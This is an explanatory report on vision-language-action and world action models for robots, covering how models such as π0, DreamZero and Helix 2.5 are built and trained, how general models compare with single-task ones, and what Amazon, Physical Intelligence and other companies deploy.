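Suppose someone tells a two-armed kitchen robot to put the cup in the sink, and the robot runs π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. π0 dates from 2024, which is old for this field, but several newer models follow similar steps. The paper *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model works.

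### From camera image to motor movement

π0 receives two or three camera images, the command and the current angle of every joint. An encoder turns each image into a series of tokens, which are lists of numbers of a fixed length. The model turns the words of the command into tokens of the same length, so one network can process images and words together.

That network, the backbone, is a vision-language model that developers have already trained on images and text from the web. It relates each token to the others, so it can link the word "cup" to the part of the image that shows one. Because of this web training, Physical Intelligence didn't have to collect robot data to teach π0 what a sink looks like. The backbone has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The company added a smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, which handles joint angles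 and movements.

Amazon's FAR-1 has 62 billion parameters, about 19 times as many as π0. Most of them belong to a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. This lets the model store a great deal while using only some of its parameters for each token, although the computer still needs enough memory to hold them all.

The model then has to produce movements. Early vision-language-action models did this the way a chatbot produces words. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model, Google's RT-2, which uses seven numbers to move, turn and close the robot's hand and an eighth to end the task. It divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins and outputs the bin numbers as text. If the hand could move up to 10 cm forwards or backwards in one step (an invented range), each bin would be about 0.8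 mm wide, and bin 192 would mean 5 cm forwards.

The models in that project ran 3 to 10 times a second. π0 sends some robots 50 actions a second for delicate work such as folding laundry. With seven numbers for each action, simple binning would need 350 tokens for every second of movement. Neighbouring actions are also nearly identical at that rate, so a model can score well in training by copying the previous token while learning little about the task. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues solved this in *FAST* (2025) by compressing the movements before turning them into tokens, much as JPEG compresses a photograph.

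π0 uses flow matching instead, a variant of the diffusion method behind many image generators. It starts with random numbers in place of the planned movements and corrects them in ten steps:

new plan = old plan + 0.1 × *v*

Here *v* is the correction that the action expert calculates from the old plan, the images, the command and the joint angles. In training, developers mix recorded movements with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads back to the recording. Different starting noise can lead to different movements, which is useful when several movements would work. For example, if a robot could pass a glass on the left or the right, a model that predicted the average of the two paths would steer the robot into the glass.

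π0 plans 50 actions at a time, a group known as an action chunk. On a gaming graphics card, it takes 14 milliseconds to encode three images, 32 to run the backbone and 27 for the ten corrections, or 73 in total. A 50 Hz robot carries out the first 25 actions, which takes half a second, and then π0 plans again from new images. The robot's own controllers turn each action into motor currents.

During that half-second, π0 uses no new images. If someone moves the cup just after the cameras have recorded it, the arm keeps reaching for the cup's old position until the next chunk begins. Black and colleagues tried combining overlapping chunks, but the robot performed worse.

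### Predicting what the cameras will record

Still images from the web teach a model what objects are, but little about how they move. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can carry a drink can to a picture of a named celebrity, but can't untie a shoelace unless its training data included that skill.

These Nvidia researchers built DreamZero from a video generator instead. It is a world action model, which predicts both what will happen and what the robot should do. Its prediction has two parts:

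P(video, actions | past) = P(video | past) × P(actions | past and predicted video)

A video generator already does the first part. For the second, the model learns from robot data which movements would produce that video. One network calculates both together. For the kitchen robot, it would generate a short video of the gripper closing on the cup and the matching joint movements. Most of DreamZero's failures happened because the generated video was wrong and the robot followed it accurately.

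Generating video takes a lot of computing. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, and the basic version needed 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. The researchers cut this to about 150 milliseconds, partly by reducing the number of correction steps from 16 to one. The model now plans the next chunk of movement while the robot carries out the previous one. New camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in the video don't build up.

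Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a smaller world action model, with 7 billion parameters. The company's figures imply that its fastest version takes about 32 milliseconds per prediction on an Nvidia data-centre chip, roughly the same as π0.5, the successor to π0. But each prediction covers 2.13 seconds of movement, compared with one second for π0.5, so a robot that used the entire prediction before taking new images would be slower to respond if someone moved the cup.

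FLUX 3 Action still needs fine-tuning for each type of robot. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces Dream-1, a world action model that needs no fine-tuning for a new robot if it has two arms and parallel grippers, whose fingers close towards each other. Dream-1's developers include the team behind DreamZero. A short program sends the robot's observations to Dream-1 over the internet and receives actions in return. The company's demonstrations, some of them simulated, include Rethink's Baxter and the PR2, a research robot from 18 years ago. These robots differ greatly in age and size, but their shared layout makes transfer between them much easier than transfer to a single arm or a five-fingered hand.

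### From broad training to practice

Training starts with the backbone. O'Neill and colleagues compared two copies of a 5-billion-parameter model, only one of which had first been trained on web data. The web-trained copy succeeded in 47% of tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, compared with 1% for the other.

Developers next train the model on movement data from many sources. The Open X-Embodiment project pooled over a million recordings from 34 laboratories and 22 types of robot. It aligned them only roughly, so the same seven-number command could produce very different motions on different robots. Adding data from other robots still raised the success rate of Google's robot from 27% to 76% in tests of skills missing from its own data. When the researchers left out recordings from the robot arm that had performed those skills, the rate was only 43%.

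π0's developers used about 10,000 hours of their own data, from seven robot configurations and 68 tasks, along with the pooled recordings. They represented every action as 18 numbers, enough for two arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso that can rise. A robot with fewer joints has zeros in the unused places.

Most of this data came from people operating robots by remote control, which is slow and expensive. Developers now also collect data without a robot. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) describes how a person does a job with a handheld gripper that records the scene with a fisheye camera and tracks its own path.

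Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, has used this method on a large scale. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the model of the same name learned from more than 100,000 hours of recordings made with handheld devices in homes, businesses, industrial sites, offices and outdoors. Another AI model described what changed in each clip, labelling the whole collection in about two weeks. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 then trained on about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots, to learn to control robot bodies and follow ordinary instructions. Xiaomi recorded each arm movement relative to the gripper's current position, so moving 10 cm forwards is recorded as the same numbers on every robot and on the handheld device.

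To find out how much the handheld data helped, Xiaomi's researchers trained versions of the model on different amounts of it, from none to about 20,000 hours. They gave every version the same second stage of training, then tested them all in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. Average success rose from 26% without handheld data to 53% with 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. Larger models also did better, and with 20,000 hours the smallest (2.6 billion parameters) reached 61% and the largest (10.5 billion) 79%.

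The last doubling of the data cut failures by about a fifth, from 31% to 25%. At that rate, halving them would take about nine times the data. This is a rough estimate from two data points, but it is lower than the median of 24 times that Sartor and Thompson found in older studies. The test used only a fifth of Xiaomi's data. All four tasks, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, were in the second-stage training, so the test measured transfer to new places and objects but not to new tasks.

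Fine-tuning usually comes next, with a small set of good demonstrations of one job. Black and colleagues explain that a model needs both kinds of data because good demonstrations contain few mistakes, and a model trained only on them wouldn't learn to recover from one. The broad data is less polished but contains many recoveries.

The amount of extra data that developers report using has fallen quickly:

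| Model | What was new | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | A task | 5 hours for the simplest, 100 or more for the hardest |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (2026) | A task | Under 10 hours on average |
| GEN-1 (2026), from the company Generalist | A task | About 1 hour |
| DreamZero (2026) | A type of robot | 30 minutes |
| Dream-1 (2026) | A two-armed robot with parallel grippers | None |

Each developer chose its own tasks and standard of success, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. The one-hour figure for GEN-1 comes from Generalist, which also reports that a newer version, GEN-1.5, can learn a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration.

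A robot can then improve through practice, using reinforcement learning, which favours actions that lead to better results. *π∗0.6* (2025) introduces a method for this called RECAP. Suppose the kitchen robot makes many attempts to move the cup, and people correct some of them. The developers train a second network, the value function, to estimate at any moment how well the attempt is likely to end. If the estimate drops when the robot grips the cup by its wet rim, that action gets a "bad" label, while a firm grip on the handle gets a "good" one. The developers train the main model on all the attempts, with these labels as an extra input, and set the label to "good" when they deploy the robot. The model can therefore learn from poor attempts as well as from demonstrations, as *ExToken* (2026) points out.

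### A planner that calls separate skills

A general language model can also direct a robot without controlling its joints. It receives the command and a list of available skills, then writes a plan such as "find the cup, grasp it, move to the sink, let go." Each skill is a separate program or a small model for that one movement.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement simplifies complex planning, but somebody must first build the skills and connect them reliably to the planner. Errors can also accumulate. If a job needs five skills and each works 97% of the time (an invented figure), the job succeeds only 86% of the time, unless the planner detects a failure and retries. If nobody has built a skill for opening a dishwasher, the planner can at best request help.

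Large reasoning models are too slow to control motors directly, but a plan only has to change every few seconds. Many developers therefore combine a planner with a general controller instead of a library of separate skills. In some tests of π0, a vision-language model split the job of clearing a table into commands for π0 to carry out, such as picking up a napkin. These commands improved π0's performance, though less than a human expert's commands did. Black Forest Labs found that a faster controller also lowers the running cost per success of such a combination. Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025) puts both parts in one model and trains them together. One module interprets the scene and the instruction, and the other generates movements.

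The choice affects which costs a robot company can share across its products. The company can use one planner in all of them, but each separately developed skill needs enough buyers to pay for its development. With a general controller, the company has already paid much of the cost of a new skill through the broad training.

### What tasks share

Nearly every task can use the same ability to recognise objects and understand instructions. Tasks also share physical regularities, such as cups falling when nothing supports them and drawers sliding in only one direction. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) measured how much carries over to new tasks by training a model on 4,000 hours of handheld data and testing its predictions on ten tasks absent from that data. More training improved predictions for every family of tasks, but the rate of improvement depended on which kinds of interaction the data contained. A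 developer with thousands of hours of data on picking up and putting down objects may therefore have much less to offer a customer who needs to insert plugs.

Other work has to be done separately for each job or site. Calibration measures where the cameras sit relative to the arm and the work surface, and even two identical robots can need separate calibration. An error of a few millimetres may not matter when moving a cup, but it could stop a robot from fitting a part into a tight fixture. Grippers also vary with the job. Generalist says GEN-1 now works with a broad range of grippers and hands, which would save on software, but the customer still has to buy one that suits the product.

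Force limits are especially hard to share. A wine glass and a tight jar lid need very different amounts of force, and none of π0's inputs measures force directly. GAO reports that force sensors in joints and pressure sensors on hands remain expensive, or don't work well enough for tasks that need a strong grip or a gentle touch. So someone has to set and test the limits for each job.

A platform's developer can spread the cost of the backbone and broad training over all its customers, and the cost of fine-tuning over those with the same task. Calibration, grippers and testing add to the cost of each robot. In the earlier example, the break-even volume depended more on the cost per robot than on the cost of adapting the platform to a task.

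## Do general models outperform robots trained for one job?

Sharing a model saves its developer money, but customers care whether the robot works. The claim that general models beat specialised ones can mean several things. Suppose a commercial laundry wants its towels folded. A robot developer could train one model only on towel folding, fine-tune a general model on the same data, and compare how well they fold. It could also test the general model without any towel data. The laundry may only want to know whether a robot would beat a conventional towel-folding machine. A general model could fold much better than the towel-only model and still do worse than the machine.

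### Fine-tuned against trained from scratch

The most careful test of fine-tuned general models against single-task models is the Toyota Research Institute study mentioned earlier for its savings in data, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The researchers trained the general model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, drawn from public collections and more than 500 of the institute's own tasks, and gave the single-task models the same design. The study included 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026).

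The people running the real trials didn't know which model was controlling the robot, and they tested the models in random order. Before each attempt, they arranged the objects to match a picture laid over the camera image, so every model started from the same scene. Each model had 50 attempts at each real task and usually 200 at each simulated one.

The table shows how often one model's success rate was higher by a statistically significant margin. Familiar tasks, unlike new ones, were in the general training data. In some tests, the researchers deliberately changed the conditions from those in training.

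| Tasks | Fine-tuned general model better | No clear difference | Single-task model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, real robots | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Familiar, real robots, changed conditions | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Familiar, simulated | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Familiar, simulated, changed conditions | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| New and complex, real robots | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| New and complex, simulated | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New and complex, simulated, changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 0 |

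The general model was better in 23 of these 55 comparisons and worse in two. On familiar simulated tasks, it seldom had a clear advantage unless conditions changed. Neither model succeeded often at the complex tasks, such as setting a breakfast table or slicing an apple, so the researchers also counted the steps each completed. By that measure, the general model did better on four of the five real-world tasks. The single-task model never set the breakfast table successfully.

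In one of its two defeats, the fine-tuned model turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of 200 simulated attempts. In 89 of those attempts, the robot never left its starting position. Strangely, it didn't freeze like this when conditions changed. In the other defeat, stacking plates, the researchers found no single fault that explained the result.

The general model's clearest advantage was that it needed less data. In simulation, it matched the single-task models with less than 30% of the task data. On the real breakfast-table task, it needed only 15% of the data to beat a single-task model trained on all of it. But the benefit of broader training shrinks as task data accumulates, and the Toyota researchers suggest that a model with less pretraining may be good enough for a developer with plenty of task data. High-volume jobs, where a specialised machine is most likely to be profitable, can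 also support the most data collection.

These success rates don't show how well either model would do in a factory, because the researchers chose hard tasks and aimed for about 50% success. They scored success and completed steps, not speed. They also tested a single trained copy of each model, so some of the differences could come from luck in training.

Developers have mostly accepted the case for pretraining. Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained model, although investors' enthusiasm for such models could partly explain this. But each winning model in Toyota's tests ended up specialized for a single task, so the study supports sharing a pretrained model between products, not buying one robot for many jobs.

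### Unfamiliar homes

Toyota's researchers also tested their general model without fine-tuning, on tasks included in its training. In eight comparisons on real robots, it was worse than the single-task model three times and never clearly better. In simulation, the two were about equal overall. The researchers later found an error in how they had scaled the training data, which may have reduced the general model's performance. They left the version without fine-tuning out of the main tests on new tasks because they didn't expect it to succeed.

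Figure, an American maker of humanoids, reported a more impressive result in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing tasks there "without any new training". The model, Helix 2.5, succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. A version without Figure's human-behaviour data succeeded in 9%.

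*Figure租了30套房*, a report from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), explains that Figure had already trained the robots on each of the three chores (tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels) with data from other places. The homes, toys, bedding and towels were new to the robots, but because of that earlier training, this wasn't quite a general model working without fine-tuning.

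The scoring was strict. For example, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and the attempt failed if a person stepped in for safety even once. In Figure's videos, the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了* (2026).

The jump from 9% to 56% measures the value of Index, a collection of recordings of human behaviour. In *Introducing Index*, Figure says it gathers the recordings through a phone app and receives about 35 minutes of new ones every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. Both versions had the same design and task data, but the weaker one started from random weights, whereas the previous Helix model had started from an existing vision-language model. A developer building a specialised robot could do the same, so 9% is probably lower than a good single-task model would score.

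Figure's comparison with its previous model, Helix 02, is more useful to a buyer. Figure had to collect data where Helix 02 would work. With half as much task data and none from the test homes, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate Helix 02 reached at a single site. If other companies can repeat this, a robot maker could avoid paying to collect data in every customer's home, one of the larger costs of adapting a general robot.

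Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation, rather than agility or dexterity, the biggest challenge in robotics. The company trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it performed almost as well as a version trained in those homes. Rivière and Denain add that it often failed on the first try and that the videos were sped up by as much as ten times. A later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took it at least ten times as long as a person.

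These tests all involve a known chore in a new place. Generalist's GEN-1 is also a fine-tuned model and needs about an hour of data for a new task. Matching a specialist at a job without any data from that job would be a much larger achievement than anything Toyota or Figure tested.

### Learned robots and purpose-built machines

The best learned robot may still be worse than a machine designed for the job. Direct comparisons are rare, but Epoch AI's review suggests where learned robots are good enough to compete. In it, Rivière and Denain judged 14 tasks by the best robot available for each, whatever its shape. They left out robots that follow fixed scripts, which do most factory work.

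Only two of the 14 tasks had reached "production deployment": picking items of varying weight and fragility, and navigating underwater. Two more, food delivery and carrying people through buildings, were in pilot use. Robots could do three others fairly reliably in controlled settings. The remaining seven, including cooking, connecting cables inside a computer and assembling IKEA furniture, were further from use.

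Some of those conclusions now need updating. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's July results for tying a rubbish bag, and the other newer numbers come from Figure and Google DeepMind.

| Task | Verdict in February 2026 | Evidence at the time | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick varied items | Production deployment | Over 99% success, at about human speed or faster | Humanoid picked metal brackets with 96% success; speed undisclosed |
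| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on jeans | Helix 2.5 folded towels in unfamiliar homes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Worked in new homes, but often not at the first try | Helix 2.5 averaged 56% on three chores in 30 homes |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot had closed the bag | Gemini Robotics 2 tied a bag in 44% of attempts |

The newer results considerably strengthen the evidence for transfer between homes. Robots have now attempted to close a rubbish bag, though they don't yet do it reliably. None of these results involves commercial use of a household robot.

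Robots already used for commercial picking are not very general. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that moves items in and out of storage compartments, in an area without people. Boston Dynamics' Stretch seems to unload boxes faster than a person can, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. The figure of over 99% for such robots comes from interviews with roboticists rather than a published test. Both machines can handle unfamiliar objects, but their makers designed each for one kind of work.

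Rivière and Denain conclude that conventional automation will outperform a learned skill that doesn't transfer to new objects or places. That seems right for long production runs, where a fixture holds every part in the same place.

The laundry's choice between a robot with a learned folding model and a dedicated folding machine is closer. DYNA Robotics reported that its robot, which runs a learned model, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success, at about 60% of a person's speed. At one commercial laundry, its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. These results are good, but the napkins and towels were simple and uniform, which also suits a dedicated machine. The laundry would need to compare each machine's cost per accepted towel.

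Working longer hours makes up for some of a robot's slowness. At 60% of human speed, a robot that runs for 20 hours does 12 hours of human work. Figure's parcel-sorting humanoid, which reached about 95% accuracy in an hour-long demonstration, worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. In 20 hours it would do about five hours of human work, less than one ordinary shift. A household may not mind a slow robot, since nobody has to wait while it folds laundry.

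### What 96% means on a production line

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported 96% success with its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets from loose bins in the order the line needed them and put each into the matching container. Another Gemini model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. DeepMind called it a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of attempts, their duration or the line's speed.

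It didn't publish the amount of task data either. STAR Market Daily (2026) reports that Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the robot's maker, Apptronik, said performance had improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly on the real line. The 96% is therefore another result for a general model that developers had adapted to one job.

If the rate applies to single picks, the robot fails 40 times in 1,000, or once every 25 picks on average. At 99.9% it fails once. Suppose each pick takes ten seconds and each failure takes up a minute of a worker's time (both invented figures):

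| | 96% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 picks | 40 | 1 |
| Average time between failures | About 4 minutes | About 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Worker's time per 1,000 picks | 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| Chance that a container of ten brackets is right | 66% | 99% |

At 96%, the robot needs nearly a quarter of one worker's time. If that worker costs $50,000 a year, the failures cost about $12,000 a year for each shift. In less than four years, they would add another $40,000 to the $40,000 gap between the general robot and the specialised one in the earlier break-even example.

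If Google counted each whole container as one attempt, the success rate per pick would be higher. A robot that fills 96% of ten-bracket containers correctly gets about 99.6% of its picks right.

Some failures don't require human help. When a Helix 2.5 robot missed a toy in one of Figure's videos, it tried again from another angle. DYNA's napkin folder completed its 24-hour run without help, even though it failed on about five napkins. But a robot can only retry when it detects an error. If it puts the wrong bracket in a container and doesn't detect the mistake, the bracket may stay there until an assembly worker reaches for the part.

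A small trial isn't enough to distinguish a 96% success rate from a 99.9% one. A robot that succeeds 96% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 50 attempts without a failure. Showing a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 successes in a row. A picking robot can make that many attempts in about a day, so a company that believed its robot had reached 99.9% could easily publish such a run.

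### Language models that control robots

Robot foundation models now have competition from even more general models. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model meant mainly for work on computers, and people soon connected it to robot arms. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, Astra had painted a good likeness. Other users had it slice cucumbers and move blocks.

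Astra specified the positions the gripper should move to, instead of only planning for a separate controller. It briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of π0.5 and other models trained on robot data. But π0.5 dates from 2025 and is no longer Physical Intelligence's latest model, so Astra's lead doesn't show that it would beat the best robot models of late 2026.

Rankings like this one are also fragile. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that real robot tests are expensive and that people start to cheat once a benchmark matters. On RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of models, some teams often left assigned evaluations unfinished.

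The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes in November. With so few episodes, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 71%. The score is hardly comparable to Helix 2.5's 56%, because Figure's robots were handling real bedding in strangers' homes.

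A language model's performance depends heavily on how testers connect it to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a trained controller or have simple tools for orienting themselves. It concluded that they still couldn't control humanoids without such a controller. A language model's good score may therefore depend a lot on the robot-specific software beneath it.

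Speed is the larger obstacle for now. Astra takes seconds to plan its next movement, while π0 takes less than a tenth of a second. Testers can pause a simulation while Astra plans, but a real robot has to react quickly when a box starts slipping out of its gripper. Astra is also too large to run on the robot, so the robot would need a smaller model in case its internet connection failed.

Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement well, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and won't take over the whole field. If Zhang is right, companies selling robot foundation models may lose business to chatbot makers, who can spread their development costs over far more customers. If Shen is right, robots will probably use both kinds of model, with a specialised controller still handling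 contact with objects.

### Touch and dexterity

Rodney Brooks, the founder of Rethink Robotics, doubts that current methods can teach robots to do that part well. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he objected to plans to train humanoids mainly on videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numb fingertips struggle to pick up and strike a match even when they can see it. Videos contain none of this touch information, so more of them would not be enough. Brooks argued that learning from huge datasets had worked for speech and images because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture them, and that there is no comparable tradition for touch.

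Physical Intelligence's robots are the best evidence against him. They have turned keys in locks and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, apparently because extra demonstrations made up for the lack of force sensing. Both tasks come from the Robot Olympics, an informal set of household challenges whose designer had expected several to require force sensing. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do without it (Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*).

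The robots were still unreliable, however. With under nine hours of data for most tasks, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average across the challenges. Rivière and Denain note that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key, and that the company hadn't shown it working on other locks. Brooks could reasonably point out that a person can open an unfamiliar lock in the dark.

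Figure has partly conceded Brooks's point about touch by adding touch sensors to its robot's fingertips and cameras to its palms. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the company says these additions let the robot do tasks it couldn't do before, such as taking out single pills and dispensing exact amounts from a syringe. If these results hold up outside demonstrations, Brooks was right that robots need touch but too pessimistic about how soon developers would provide it.

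Hands with several fingers remain much less reliable than simple grippers. According to Google DeepMind's own figures, reported by Humanoid.guide, Gemini Robotics 2 with a five-fingered hand unscrewed a light bulb on 92% of attempts but screwed one in on only 36%, probably because the hand has to line up the thread first. It closed a ziplock bag on 40% of attempts. With two-fingered grippers on a pair of standard arms, the same model reached 74.2% on general picking and placing.

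Progress has been quick on some contact-heavy tasks. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (智东西, 2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, where an earlier model had failed every time. The battery maker CATL claims 99% success at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, a job that is usually very difficult for robots. These humanoids repeat that one job on CATL's own product, so they need far less general dexterity than a household robot would.

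## What are companies building, buying and abandoning?

In 2026, developers and investors are putting a lot of money into general models, while customers mostly buy robots for one kind of work.

### Renting a shared model

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's over the internet. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how the service works. A customer records demonstrations on its own robot, uploads them, and starts fine-tuning a model on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. The finished model stays on those computers, so the robot sends its observations there and receives movement commands back. The customer then studies the failures, records more data to correct them, and trains again.

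Before the launch, Physical Intelligence worked with companies that had very different problems, such as a garment that was inside out or an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop. The companies all improved their robots by repeating this cycle, so Physical Intelligence built a service around it. Almond, an early user, makes a two-armed robot called Axol. After four days with the service, Axol could smooth the edges of spacers that go into other Axols. Another partner, Actor, has a wheel loader that operates with nobody inside, filling a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah.

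Physical Intelligence argues that construction, surgery and warehouse automation "each requires an entire company", and that the work would be insurmountable if each company also had to solve robot intelligence from scratch. This is a good argument for a general model but not for a general robot, since Actor's machine is still a wheel loader. The arrangement also suits Physical Intelligence, because its customers pay for the hardware, integration and testing on site, and it learns from their failures where its models need work.

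Companies with enough money may prefer not to depend on a supplier. Figure, Tesla and Amazon all develop their own models. Running a model remotely can also cause problems in some workplaces, and a few of the API's early users had trouble with their network connections. A model like π0 plans about a second of movement at a time, so a robot can keep working through a brief delay but not an outage.

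Dream Labs charges from $3 an hour for its model, Dream-1, which is far below a worker's wage. But a robot working at a quarter of a person's speed would need $12 of model time to do what a person does in an hour. Running the model for one shift a day, or about 2,000 hours a year, would cost $6,000 a year. In the earlier break-even example, those fees would add $40,000 to the cost of the general robot in less than seven years. This would halve the volume at which a specialised machine becomes cheaper, unless that machine rented a model too.

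A robot's hardware can cost less than its model fees. Dream Labs cites a $2,000 two-armed setup that costs less than the model fees for its first five months of single-shift work. It also counts seven "semi-humanoids" that cost less than $15,000 each and have wheels, two arms and simple grippers.

Dream Labs doesn't expect businesses to be the first buyers of these cheap robots. It says a business makes a "spreadsheet decision" and will buy a robot only if it beats a person on cost, speed or reliability. Consumers may accept less. Dream Labs hopes that cheap robots in homes will supply training data, as privately owned cars did for driving software. In August, more than 10,000 people paid $399 for Microduck, a small walking robot from the AI company Hugging Face, within four days. But those sales came to about $4 million, and Microduck is meant mainly to be cute, so they are weak evidence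 that households will pay for a robot that does chores.

### What customers buy in volume

The most successful household robot does one chore. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks says that iRobot, a company he founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, after years of competition from cheaper vacuums. A narrow robot can sell in large numbers without making its developer rich, which helps explain why investors look for something harder to copy.

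Surgical robots have been much more profitable. Intuitive Surgical had almost 10,000 of its da Vinci systems in hospitals at the end of 2024, and its revenue that year was more than $8 billion. Most of this came from instruments, accessories and servicing rather than new robots. A surgeon controls every movement, and the hospital changes the instruments to suit the operation, so the same robot can do many kinds of surgery, though it has no use outside surgery.

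Warehouses buy different machines for moving, picking and unloading. The logistics company DHL has used the Stretch robot to unload trailers since 2023, and in May 2025 it signed a memorandum with Boston Dynamics for 1,000 more robots. A memorandum is weaker than a firm order, but DHL probably found the robot worth its cost, since it asked for more after two years of use.

### Amazon's million robots

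Amazon is unusual because it develops, builds and uses its own robots. It deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025, according to Robotics 24/7's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model to power its robotic fleet* (2025), and has robots in more than 300 buildings. Most are task-specific machines descended from the single type of shelf-carrying robot Amazon started with in 2012.

| System | Job | Use |
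|---|---|---|
| Hercules | Lifts and carries stock weighing up to 1,250 pounds | In the main fleet |
| Pegasus | Carries single packages on a small conveyor | In the main fleet |
| Proteus, current version | Moves carts in loading-dock areas | 25 US sites |
| STARK | Handles plastic totes | Piloted in Barcelona, with 15 European sites planned by 2027 |
| Blue Jay | Picks, stores and consolidates items | Tested at one site, dropped by February 2026 |
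| FAR-1 | One general model in place of several specialised ones | About 500 robots, with a tenfold expansion planned for 2027 |

Although DeepFleet is one of Amazon's foundation models, its only purpose is to direct robots so that they cause less congestion. Amazon trained it on data about how stock moves through the company's buildings, and says it cuts the robots' travel time by 10%. A robot that finishes each trip in 90% of the time can make 11% more trips, so across a million robots DeepFleet could be worth up to 110,000 extra machines. The real gain must be smaller, because robots also spend time waiting and loading, and not all of Amazon's robots travel. Few other companies have enough robots to justify developing such a narrow model.

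Amazon is making some machines more flexible. A new version of its Proteus warehouse robot, due in Europe in the first half of 2027, will work across the warehouse floor, according to Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). Employees will tell it what needs doing in ordinary language, and it will work out the priority, route and timing. Because Proteus has no arms, these changes expand where it can work more than the range of jobs it can do.

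Amazon's Blue Jay coordinated several robotic arms to pick items, store them and consolidate orders in one workspace, replacing three robotic stations. Greenawalt (2025) wrote in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* that it could handle about 75% of the types of item Amazon stores and would become a core technology for same-day delivery sites. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the announcement that it no longer used Blue Jay but would use the underlying technology in other systems.

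Amazon gave no reason in the note for ending Blue Jay, so the decision is weak evidence against combining jobs. One possible problem is that a site would still need people or another machine to handle the other 25% of item types, much as a corn farmer with a Fordson tractor still needed horses.

The speed of Blue Jay's development may matter more than its cancellation. Amazon took it from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more years for earlier systems, by testing dozens of prototypes in simulation. If AI makes specialised machines this much quicker to develop, companies can break even on fewer units and lose less when they abandon a machine that disappoints.

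Amazon argues that one general model, FAR-1, can do the work of several specialists. A tenfold expansion would put it on about 5,000 robots, or 0.5% of the fleet. That would be a small deployment for Amazon but good evidence of customer demand, because Amazon pays for integration and failures itself and could use many task-specific machines instead. However, Amazon also paid to develop the model, which gives it a reason to keep using it that an outside buyer wouldn't have.

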